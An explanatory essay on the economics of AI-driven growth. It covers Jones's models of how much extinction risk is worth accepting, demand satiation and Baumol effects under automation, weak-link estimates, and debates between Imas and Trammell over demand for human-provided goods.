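In his simpler model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration. All the growth and all the danger arrive at the outset, and if people survive, they live at the new level of consumption for ever. Running the AI for one more year then adds about g × c × u′(c) to annual utility, where g is the growth rate. The cost is a chance δ of losing all of u(c), with the utility of being dead set at zero. Society should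 continue as long as

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) ≤ g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, based on a typical value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old. The ratio today is about six. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the right side is ten, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from about six years' consumption to ten.

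How much growth that takes depends on curvature. If today's American consumption is 1 and curvature is 2, a utility ceiling of 7 matches today's value of life, and the left side becomes 7c − 1. It reaches ten when consumption is 1.57, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4%. With a curvature of 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, when consumption is up by 27% and the total risk is 2%. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the right side drops to five, and Americans should not run the AI at all under any of the three curvatures.

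If utility has a curvature of 2, people would keep saving indefinitely in an economy growing by 24% a year. But once they were 57% richer, they would reject growth of 10% a year if it came with a 1% annual risk of extinction. To save, they only have to give up consumption, which matters less to them as they get richer, whereas the risk threatens their lives, which become more valuable in terms of consumption. Bounded utility can therefore hold back dangerous growth long before it holds back growth in general.

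Poorer people have more to gain. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. At a risk of 2% a year, they would want to run the AI for more than five years, while the average American would want to shut it down immediately.

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He calculates the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking for 10% growth, and for a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption at once. He also considers AI that halves the ordinary death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

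| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is easy to reconstruct. With a curvature of 2, an American today has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, infinite consumption is worth a risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3%. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling, and with Jones's discount rate that halves the figure to 7.1%. Growth of 10% raises utility nearly as much as infinite consumption does, and Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that it "would be just as good as a singularity".

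A ceiling on utility matters more here than it does for saving. Without one, infinite consumption would bring infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and thinks this fits with many economists' preference for curvatures above 1. But all three functions have a ceiling, so its presence can't explain the large difference between the lowest and highest rows.

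Longer lives raise the extinction risk people would accept because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as that risk. Extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. With a curvature of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%. Giving more weight to the future strengthens the effect. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the future counts almost fully, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, but with the death rate halved it rises above 90%. That model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. People whose consumption is already high could therefore still want dangerous AI for its medical advances.

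These calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than Jones's figures allow. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, is still mainly about when to continue with AI and when to stop.

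In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, if a life is valued at $10 million. That is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If safety spending made AI safe enough, rapid growth could go ahead.

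Jones's models describe what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would choose. But a company that builds a dangerous AI collects much of the profit and bears only a small part of the expected loss, and a government may fear that a rival will build it anyway. Unless voters or governments can restrain both, growth could continue well past the point where most people would want it to stop.

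## Spending that shifts to goods machines cannot improve

A household can buy more machine-made goods every year and still spend most of its money on other things. Falling prices alone can cause this, even if preferences are homothetic.

Suppose a worker can make ten shirts a day or give ten haircuts. Workers can switch jobs freely, so a shirt costs the same as a haircut, and people buy one shirt for every haircut. New machines then let each shirtmaker produce 100 shirts a day, while a barber still gives ten haircuts. Barbers have to earn as much as shirtmakers or they would leave for the factory, so a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. If people now buy ten shirts per haircut, they still spend equal amounts on each. If they buy only three, they spend 30 cents on shirts for every dollar on haircuts.

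This price-driven Baumol effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people shift their purchases towards a good when its relative price falls by 1%. As a good gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. In the shirt example the elasticity is about 0.5.

Agriculture's share of GDP is falling towards zero, as is manufacturing's in many countries, as Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. This is partly because of prices, but people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Computers are a more recent case. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of American business income has fallen to 3%,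 after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s.

### The ceiling in the constant-elasticity formula

Economists usually combine goods with a formula that keeps the elasticity the same at all quantities. Suppose that people have to make a share f of all goods and machines make the rest. If M is the quantity of each machine-made good and H the quantity of each human-made good, total consumption is

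C = ((1 − f)M^ρ + fH^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity. These preferences are homothetic, so growth in C is also growth in real GDP, if we leave investment aside.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and M^ρ shrinks towards zero as M grows. Consumption then approaches a ceiling of f^(1/ρ) × H. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to C = 1/((1 − f)/M + f/H). If f is 10% and H stays at 1, the ceiling is 10. The table shows what happens when machine-made goods start at 1 and grow by 30% a year.

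| Years | Machine-made goods | Total consumption | Share of spending on human-made goods | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| 9 | 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 14% |
| 18 | 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 2.5% |
| 26 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 0.3% |

After 26 years, people are close to satiated with machine-made goods, but only relative to the supply of human-made goods. Doubling that supply would double the ceiling.

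The formula is closely related to bounded utility. Suppose someone's satisfaction is the sum of two power functions with a curvature of 2, one for machine-made goods and one for human-made goods. With suitable weights, that person's ranking of all bundles is the same as the ranking given by the formula with an elasticity of 0.5. More generally, the elasticity is 1 divided by the curvature, so an elasticity below 1 means a curvature above 1, which puts a ceiling on the satisfaction each kind of good can provide.

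At a return of about 55%, a household with a curvature of 2 would save enough for machine-made goods to grow by 30% a year indefinitely, as in the table. Factories would keep expanding explosively while GDP growth fell toward zero.

The table leaves out one important response. Machines have taken over nine-tenths of the goods, so the people who used to make them are free to do something else. If all of them move into human-made goods, each of those goods gets ten times as much labour. H rises from 1 to 10, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. In general, moving the workers multiplies the ceiling by 1/f, which gives

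f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

### Growth as automation nears completion

The ceiling rises if machines gradually take over the goods that people make. In Aghion and colleagues' main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human-made goods every year. The human-made share approaches zero but never reaches it. A fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer goods, so it makes more of each.

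The exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ equals −1/(1 − σ), so at an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 1/f². If 1% of the remaining goods are automated each year, f falls by 1% and the ceiling rises by about 2%. In the simulation, growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding. Machines end up making almost everything, but their share of income is only about a third. Each newly automated good raises that share, while falling prices for goods already automated lower it.

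Near-complete automation is therefore compatible with quite ordinary growth, but growth can also be fast and still bounded. At the same elasticity, the ceiling would rise by 30% a year if machines took over about 12% of the remaining goods annually. Output could rise that fast only if people saved enough to build the necessary machines. If automation outpaces investment by too much, workers are no longer the limit, and growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines, as in the simple robot economy.

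The steady path also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If machines also keep improving at the jobs they already do, Aghion and colleagues expect growth, the machines' share of income, or both to rise over time. In one of their simulations, automation proceeds at the pace that keeps the machines' share constant for 150 years, and growth accelerates throughout. If machines eventually take over production of every good, nothing is left to limit output.

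### How high the ceiling is, and how fast output reaches it

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the opposite case, in which the human-made share never shrinks because people want some things only from other people. They let the output of all other goods become infinite and calculate how much GDP rises. At an elasticity of one third (ρ = −2), it rises 32-fold if people insist on human work for 10% of goods, and 8-fold if they insist on it for 25%. The growth rate depends on how long the rise takes:

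| Human-made share | Elasticity | Total rise in GDP | Yearly growth over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 8-fold | 23% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 32-fold | 41% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 0.33 | 89-fold | 57% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.71 | 3,200-fold | 124% | 17.5% | 8.4% |

A ceiling on the level of output means that growth from automation must eventually stop, but it does not limit how fast output can grow before then. A 32-fold rise could take about 13 years at 30% annual growth, or about a century at 3.5%, which is hardly faster than today's rate.

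Growth would slow well before output reached the ceiling. In the 32-fold case, if machine-made goods grow by 30% a year and all the displaced workers have moved into human-made goods by the end of the first decade, GDP grows by about 29% a year in the first decade, 9% in the second and 0.1% in the third. Measured growth could stay at 30% for longer only if machine-made output grew considerably faster than 30% a year.

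Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that a taste for human-made goods would prevent explosive growth. They consider a share of 5–10% and an elasticity of 0.7 realistic, and these values would allow GDP to rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. They also argue that even an 8-fold rise would count as explosive if it took less than a decade, though it would have to take less than eight years.

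Their case relies heavily on workers changing jobs. If the output of human-made goods stayed the same, the 32-fold rise would shrink to 3.2-fold, or 12% a year over ten years. Some workers could retrain as carers or teachers. But if people want to hear a particular singer or consult a particular doctor, retrained workers cannot add much to the supply.

### Weak links in the American economy

Many economists are less optimistic about growth than AI researchers are. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes this largely to economists' belief in "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else when they fail to improve. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much weak links matter by applying the constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, to production tasks instead of consumer goods.

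At that elasticity, output can rise only a little even if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than 20%. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP.

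These figures assume that the output of all other tasks stays fixed, as in the 3.2-fold case above. Jones and Tonetti make the same assumption, which is why output rises only 3.6-fold at their elasticity even when machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks. If everybody then moved into the remaining 5% of tasks, output would rise 72-fold.

They estimate from historical accounting of American private business that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

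Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. (Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.) The machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, so improving them further would have added almost nothing to growth.

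Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation speeds up the invention of new ideas, which speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. In a later version of this scenario, from Jones's (2026) slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth is 13% in 2040.

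The elasticity makes a big difference in the long run. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between output and ideas in a number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, growth settles at

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the simulation that continues past trends, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so growth would eventually reach 19% a year. An earlier draft, from January 2026, used an elasticity of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti calculated a Φ of 1.40, which makes growth explode. A rough version of their formula, with the same historical data in both cases, gives a Φ of about 0.98 at an elasticity of 0.3 and 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5. Both elasticities are within the range that economists consider plausible.

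Over the next few decades, the elasticity matters much less than the pace of automation. The January draft put incomes in 2060 at 19% above trend, not very different from the other draft's 13%. Both drafts start from the same slow historical pace of automation. Switching to the computer industry's pace, with the same elasticity, raises growth in 2040 to several times its present rate.

This supports part of the objection in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that robots will do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, after which the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy rather than the difficulty of replacing human labour. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten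 classroom. A capable robot would be able to take over the wiring, but it might not replace the kindergarten teacher if parents want a person to look after their children.

The satiation argument assumes that machines can do every productive task, so past delays in automating American industry are weak evidence for it. The argument holds only if some goods stay scarce even when robots are as capable as people.

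### Work that growth does not need

Even if people keep some work for themselves, growth may not depend on it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work. He divides this work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but people may still do some of the supplementary work. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

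Restrepo thinks machines may never take over much of what people do today. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks computing power may go instead to work critical for future progress, such as reducing existential risks. People would keep doing the rest because automating it would not be worthwhile.

The constant-elasticity formula gives a simple example of supplementary work if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of 2, with a human-made share of 10%, it becomes

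C = (0.9√M + 0.1√H)²

Suppose again that H stays at 1 while M rises to 100. Consumption rises to 83, and people spend about 1% of their money on human-made goods. At an elasticity of 0.5, consumption rose only to 9.2, and people spent 92% of their money on human-made goods. If all the human-made goods then disappeared, consumption would fall only from 83 to 81, whereas with an elasticity of 0.5 it would fall to zero.

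If machines can never do some essential tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100% in Jones and Tonetti's model, whereas Restrepo expects it to fall to zero. We cannot yet tell from the data which is right. Capital's share of American business income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. Restrepo would expect capital's share to rise, but it would also rise for a time under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions if machines were taking over new tasks quickly enough.

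Restrepo's framework can describe consumers as well as factories, because the same function can represent either output or utility. But his starting assumption rules out the case that matters most for satiation. If patients will accept only a human therapist, and no amount of other goods makes up for not having one, then computers cannot do that work, however skilled they are, and human therapy would be a bottleneck.

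### How well we know the elasticity and the human-made share

Satiation caps output only if the elasticity stays below 1 and the human-made share never shrinks to zero. Even then, explosive growth could last a decade or two unless the ceiling is low or output approaches it slowly. Growth can continue without a ceiling if the elasticity is above 1 or if machines eventually supply everything people want.

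Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are mostly below 1 but vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that supports 0.3 and two recent studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as upper limits for their model, because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from workers to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. With a human-made share of 10%, GDP could rise 27-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, 66-fold at 0.45 and nearly 50 million-fold at 0.87.

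All these estimates describe how easily businesses can replace workers with machines, not how readily a concertgoer would accept more meals or a larger house in place of live music. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.7 for consumers is their own judgement.

The estimates also come from economies where relative quantities have changed far less than they would under full automation. A constant elasticity is a convenient assumption, but people might become less willing to swap one kind of good for another once they had a thousand times as much of the first. They could also become more willing, if machine-made goods include good substitutes for human company.

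The human-made share is even harder to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have little information about how many tasks will remain unautomated, and their figure of 5–10% for goods that people want only from other people is a guess. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation, in what they call a "heroic measurement", by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken them over. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of the gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

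They project that growth ends up at about 0.5% a year if machines can never do 3% of tasks, and explodes if machines eventually do every task. Yet when they assume that AI continues past trends, the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

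## Goods that people want from other people

When preferences are homothetic, the share of spending on each good changes only if relative prices change. Real households also change these shares as they get richer. If richer people want a larger share of their goods to come from other people, spending could shift towards human work even at constant prices, and growth would increasingly depend on how much of that work people can do.

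### How higher incomes change spending

Suppose a household spends $3,000 of its $30,000 budget on food, and the income elasticity of food is 0.37, so a 1% larger budget raises food purchases by 0.37%. At constant prices, doubling the budget raises food spending to about $3,900, so its share falls from 10% to 6.5%. Goods with an elasticity above 1, which economists call luxuries, take a growing share. But a luxury that takes up nearly all of the budget must have an elasticity close to 1, because the elasticities of all goods, weighted by their budget shares, must average 1.

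Older models often assumed that people first cover a fixed quantity of basic needs, so the shift in spending died out quickly as incomes rose. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use preferences under which it continues at every level of income. Spending on good i relative to good j follows the formula

log(ωᵢ/ωⱼ) = (1 − σ) log(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ) log C + constant

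where ω is a good's share of spending, p is its price, C is real consumption and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Each good also has its own number ε, which is higher for goods that people buy more of as they get richer. The first term on the right is the effect of prices and the second is the effect of income.

Comin and colleagues use a survey of American households to estimate income elasticities of 0.37 for agricultural products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services, with σ at 0.26. They find similar values of ε for households above and below the median income, and for households in India. The table applies the American estimates to a household that initially spends 10% of its budget on agricultural products, 30% on manufactured goods and 60% on services, with prices held constant.

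| Total spending | Agricultural products | Manufactured goods | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 times higher | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 1,000 times higher | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The richest household in the table spends almost all its money on services, but it also buys about 12 times as much food as at the start and 180 times as many manufactured goods. A shift in spending therefore doesn't require satiation. In this formula, no good's income elasticity can fall below σ, so demand for food keeps growing as income rises. Such growth is hard to believe at a thousand times today's income, and the survey includes no households that rich.

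### Income and prices in the past

Comin and colleagues estimated the formula for 39 countries since the Second World War to find out which effect mattered more. They used each country's prices and incomes to predict how employment moved between sectors, then compared the contributions of the two terms. For the move from agriculture to manufacturing, income accounts for 98% of the predicted change within countries and prices for 2%. For services relative to manufacturing, the figures are 84% and 27%, which add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes moved together. Even if all of that overlap is counted as a price effect, income accounts for 73%.

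The economist Timo Boppart found that income and price effects were about equally important in the postwar United States. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Boppart's broader sectors and to his formula, which links the strength of the two effects. Their own formula explains much less about services than about agriculture. It accounts for 57% of the variation in services employment relative to manufacturing employment, including lasting differences between countries.

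The historical split is a poor guide to full automation, because relative prices could change far more than they did in the past. With σ at 0.26, a thousandfold fall in the price of manufactured goods relative to services would multiply the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactured goods by 166, for a given level of real consumption. The thousandfold rise in total spending in the table multiplies that ratio by only nine. Both effects shift spending toward services, but even on these estimates, relative prices could account for most of the shift in an AI boom.

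### A sector that sells human involvement

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, applies this history to AI in *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay. He describes a commodity as a product whose value doesn't depend on who made it. As AI makes commodities cheap, people can afford more of everything, and they spend more of their money on goods with a high income elasticity. Imas expects many of these goods to come from what he calls the relational sector, where buyers pay partly for the person providing the good. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality in this sector, as well as art and craft.

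Automating these goods would destroy some of their value, so people would still produce them even if machines were equally skilled. Their relative price would then rise, which adds a Baumol effect to the income effect. Imas also thinks demand for them is hard to satiate, partly because people want things that others cannot have.

His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although farms now produce far more. He also points out that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and that the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. The sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

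If the thesis is right, the workers in his island parable could earn money for food again, because owners who have eaten enough fish could hire them as cooks, tutors and musicians. Imas thinks that wages may well fall as a share of national income but will remain a substantial part of it. He is less hopeful about developing countries, many of which depend on producing commodities for richer ones.

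### When the person is part of the good

Trammell calls these goods "human-intrinsic" in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. One way to identify them is to ask whether buyers would still pay extra for a person if a machine could do the job at least as well.

Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but people still spend more on watching humans play than on watching computers. Taxi drivers are different, because passengers mostly just want to get somewhere. Trammell expects that nearly everyone will eventually prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and that a rich passenger with that preference would not take the Uber even if it were free.

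Many jobs contain both kinds of work. In a June 2026 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gives the example of a doctor, who fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and also talks to patients. He would still count the doctor's job as relational if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and people paid more to have a human do that part. But a doctor without paperwork can see more patients, so the supply of partly human services can grow for some time before human hours limit it.

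Teaching and therapy are harder to classify. A pupil who wants to pass an algebra exam may be happy with a good machine tutor, but one who works hard to please a particular teacher may not. Some therapy patients mainly want their symptoms to go away, while others want another person to understand them. Imas says we lack the data to sort jobs this way. He proposes asking people how much they would pay for the same service with a human or a machine at each step.

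Factory-made shirts and chairs displaced handmade ones, perhaps because few people cared who made them. Imas thinks instead that most households could not afford the handmade versions, and that demand for them could recover once basic goods cost very little. His explanation is possible, but the decline of craft is not evidence for it.

### Why today's rich may be a poor guide

Spending by rich households shows what people buy when they have more money but the same goods to choose from. Economic growth also changes how firms make those goods. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measures both effects in the United States by combining data on household spending with data on the labour used to make each good, including suppliers' labour. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. Economic growth would therefore have raised labour's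 share of income if nothing else had changed.

But labour's share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. A 2018 draft of the paper reports a fall of 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Over that period, the quality-adjusted price of equipment and software fell by 6.3% a year. Hubmer estimates an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.35, so firms spent a larger share of their costs on machines as machines became cheaper. The income effect offset this substitution until the early 1980s, but afterwards equipment prices fell faster and substitution outweighed the income effect.

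Most other studies find values below 1, at which cheaper machines would have raised labour's share. Hubmer's estimate is higher partly because it covers the whole supply chain, including cases where a firm replaces its own workers with bought-in parts or services. The fall in labour's share is also disputed. On the podcast, Imas mentions research that finds no fall if the accounting rules stay the same. Either way, Americans became much richer without labour's share rising, so something must have offset the income effect.

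*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that rising and more unequal incomes shifted demand towards sectors that employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers. It estimates that this shift accounts for 42% of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the rise for low-skilled workers. The second figure exceeds 100% because other changes pushed low-skilled workers' relative wages down.

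In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argued that AI will make existing commodities cheaper and people richer, and that both changes favour human-provided goods. But AI will also speed up the invention of new goods, which Imas's formal model leaves out. He said the rich have probably spent more than the poor on artisanal goods since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers. US wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

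He thinks this is mostly because people invented other things to buy. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income might have spent a lot on musicians and servants, but nobody could have predicted from that how an American with $40,000 a year spends money in 2026. In the same way, today's billionaires may hire private chefs only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would prefer.

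Imas replied that performers are the wrong category, because care, education and hospitality already make up a large part of the economy. He also rejected the medieval comparison, because rich people in the Middle Ages had no highly automated substitutes for handmade goods, whereas rich people today do and still spend more on human service. Trammell accepted that the share of spending on relational goods may have risen if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, but he did not accept that today's billionaires are much of a guide to how ordinary people will spend in the future.

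Trammell is right that the choices of the rich show which existing goods people want more of when they have more money, not how they would choose between those goods and later inventions. Imas has a good case for a category broader than performers, but the broader it is, the less certain we can be that people value the human element. We can be fairly confident that chess fans want human players, but we know much less about whether hospital patients want a human to take their blood pressure. On the podcast, Imas agreed that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and the human sector did not expand similarly.

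### The effect on measured growth

Suppose that new goods do not rescue demand and human time stays scarce. Trammell's essay gives an example in which satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-provided goods L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Enough machine-made goods alone give a person 10 units of satisfaction, and human-provided goods can add at most one more. Yet if L stays fixed while K keeps growing, the share of spending that goes to human-provided goods approaches 100%, because an extra machine-made good soon becomes almost worthless. The table shows what happens if both start at 1 and K grows by 30% a year.

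| Years | Machine-made goods | Share of spending on human-provided goods | Growth of measured consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 13% | 26% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 49% | 15% |
| 9 | 10.6 | 99% | 0.2% |

Machine production grows explosively throughout, but measured consumption almost stops growing within a decade. A similar slowdown took about 26 years with the constant-elasticity formula. It comes sooner here because marginal utility falls much faster under exponential utility. Households with these preferences would not save enough to expand machine production by 30% a year for long, so sustaining that pace requires rapidly improving machines or buyers other than consumers.

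Human-provided goods are also luxuries in this example. When the economy has five units of machine-made goods per person, the average person spends about half their budget on human-provided goods. At the same prices, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none, and an extremely rich person spends nearly five-sixths of their budget on them. If incomes are very unequal, the slowdown in measured growth could therefore begin while many people still want more machine-made goods.

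People who lose other jobs can move into care or teaching, but this increases the supply of human time for such work only once. If everyone spent 40 hours a week giving one-to-one lessons or care, the average person would receive 40 hours a week. Technology could not raise that number, but it could improve those hours. Trammell notes that modern sound equipment makes concerts more fun. If statisticians counted such improvements as extra output, measured growth would slow less.

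Some goods that people provide can also reach many buyers at once. Two chess players can entertain a million viewers as easily as a thousand, so their working hours don't tightly limit how much chess people watch. The growth argument applies best to services that need someone's individual attention, but the evidence on whether people would refuse a machine is weakest for those services.

### Whether people would accept machines instead

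Even people who like human service may give it up if machines offer a better use of their time. Trammell writes this as

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human-provided goods and N is the quality of machine-made experiences. If machine-made goods are plentiful and N is 0.8, a full day with people is worth 1 and a full day with machines is worth 0.8, so the person spends all their time with people. If N rises to 3, they spend all their time with machines, even if human company is free. Spending on human-provided goods then falls to zero, and a shortage of human time cannot slow growth. Films have already had a milder effect of this kind. People spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

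Recent evidence gives some support to both sides. In an experiment that Imas describes, people bid real money for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when they learned it was the only copy rather than one of many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. On the podcast, however, he said that exclusivity made no difference to the value of the AI prints. Either result suggests that people regard AI art as easy to reproduce.

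Art is an easy test for Imas's argument because buyers often care who made it, whereas people may care much less who prepared their tax return. The experiment also measured attitudes when AI art was still quite new, and people may come to value it more.

Imas's business example is Starbucks, which tried using fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats. Of these, only the notes clearly depend on a human. Starbucks also did not compare its baristas with robots that could chat and remember regular customers.

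Surveys like those Imas proposes could establish how much people would pay for a human nurse or teacher when a good machine is available. But as Patel pointed out to him, they could not measure demand for machine-made goods that do not exist yet, such as a drug that keeps making people healthier the more of it they buy.

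## Whether new goods keep raising the ceiling on wants

People can have enough of every good on sale and still want things that nobody has invented. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, repeats an example from Trammell and Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the world's richest person in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. If inventions as useful as antibiotics keep arriving, the third premise of the satiation argument fails.

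### How the ceilings add up

Trammell and Jones write a person's satisfaction at a given time as a sum over the N goods that exist at that time:

U = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_N(c_N)

Each good contributes a term to utility that is zero when the person has none of the good and approaches a ceiling as consumption of it grows. The ceiling on total utility is the sum of these ceilings. Producing more of the existing goods moves people towards the total ceiling, which rises when a new good is introduced.

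Suppose a herder gets c/(1 + c) units of satisfaction from c units of any good, so each good has a ceiling of 1. At first he can buy only horses. Later he can also buy telephones, and then antibiotics. All three goods cost the same per unit. The table shows the most satisfaction he can get from 9 or 99 units in total.

| Goods on sale | Utility from 9 units | Utility from 99 units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
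| Horses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Horses and telephones | 1.64 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Horses, telephones and antibiotics | 2.25 | 2.91 | 3 |

To a herder, nine units spread over three goods are worth more than any number of horses alone. New goods also make further spending more worthwhile. If he has nine horses and nothing else to buy, a tenth horse adds about 0.01. If he has three units of each good instead, a tenth unit adds about 0.06.

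To raise the ceiling on wants, a new good has to do something the old ones could not. Trammell's talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare* gives the counterexample of a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which offers people nothing they could not get from two ordinary loaves. Most growth models of invention since 1990 treat new goods rather like bigger loaves. A typical formula combines quantities a and b of two goods as (√a + √b)². One unit of each gives 4, but so do four units of the first good alone, so enough of the old good always makes up for the lack of the new one. Under the additive formula with ceilings, even an unlimited amount of the old good may not be enough.

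Real inventions are a mixture of the two. Some also replace older goods, as smartphones replaced pocket calculators, so they raise the total ceiling on wants by less than their own ceiling.

### Growth when demand for each product saturates

*Demand Creation and Economic Growth* (Aoki and Yoshikawa, 1999) presents a model in which growth slows because demand saturates, rather than because extra capital becomes less and less productive, as standard models assume. Sales of each product grow fast at first and then level off, so the economy keeps growing only if new products keep appearing. New products change what people want, and the new demand gives firms a reason to invest in more capital.

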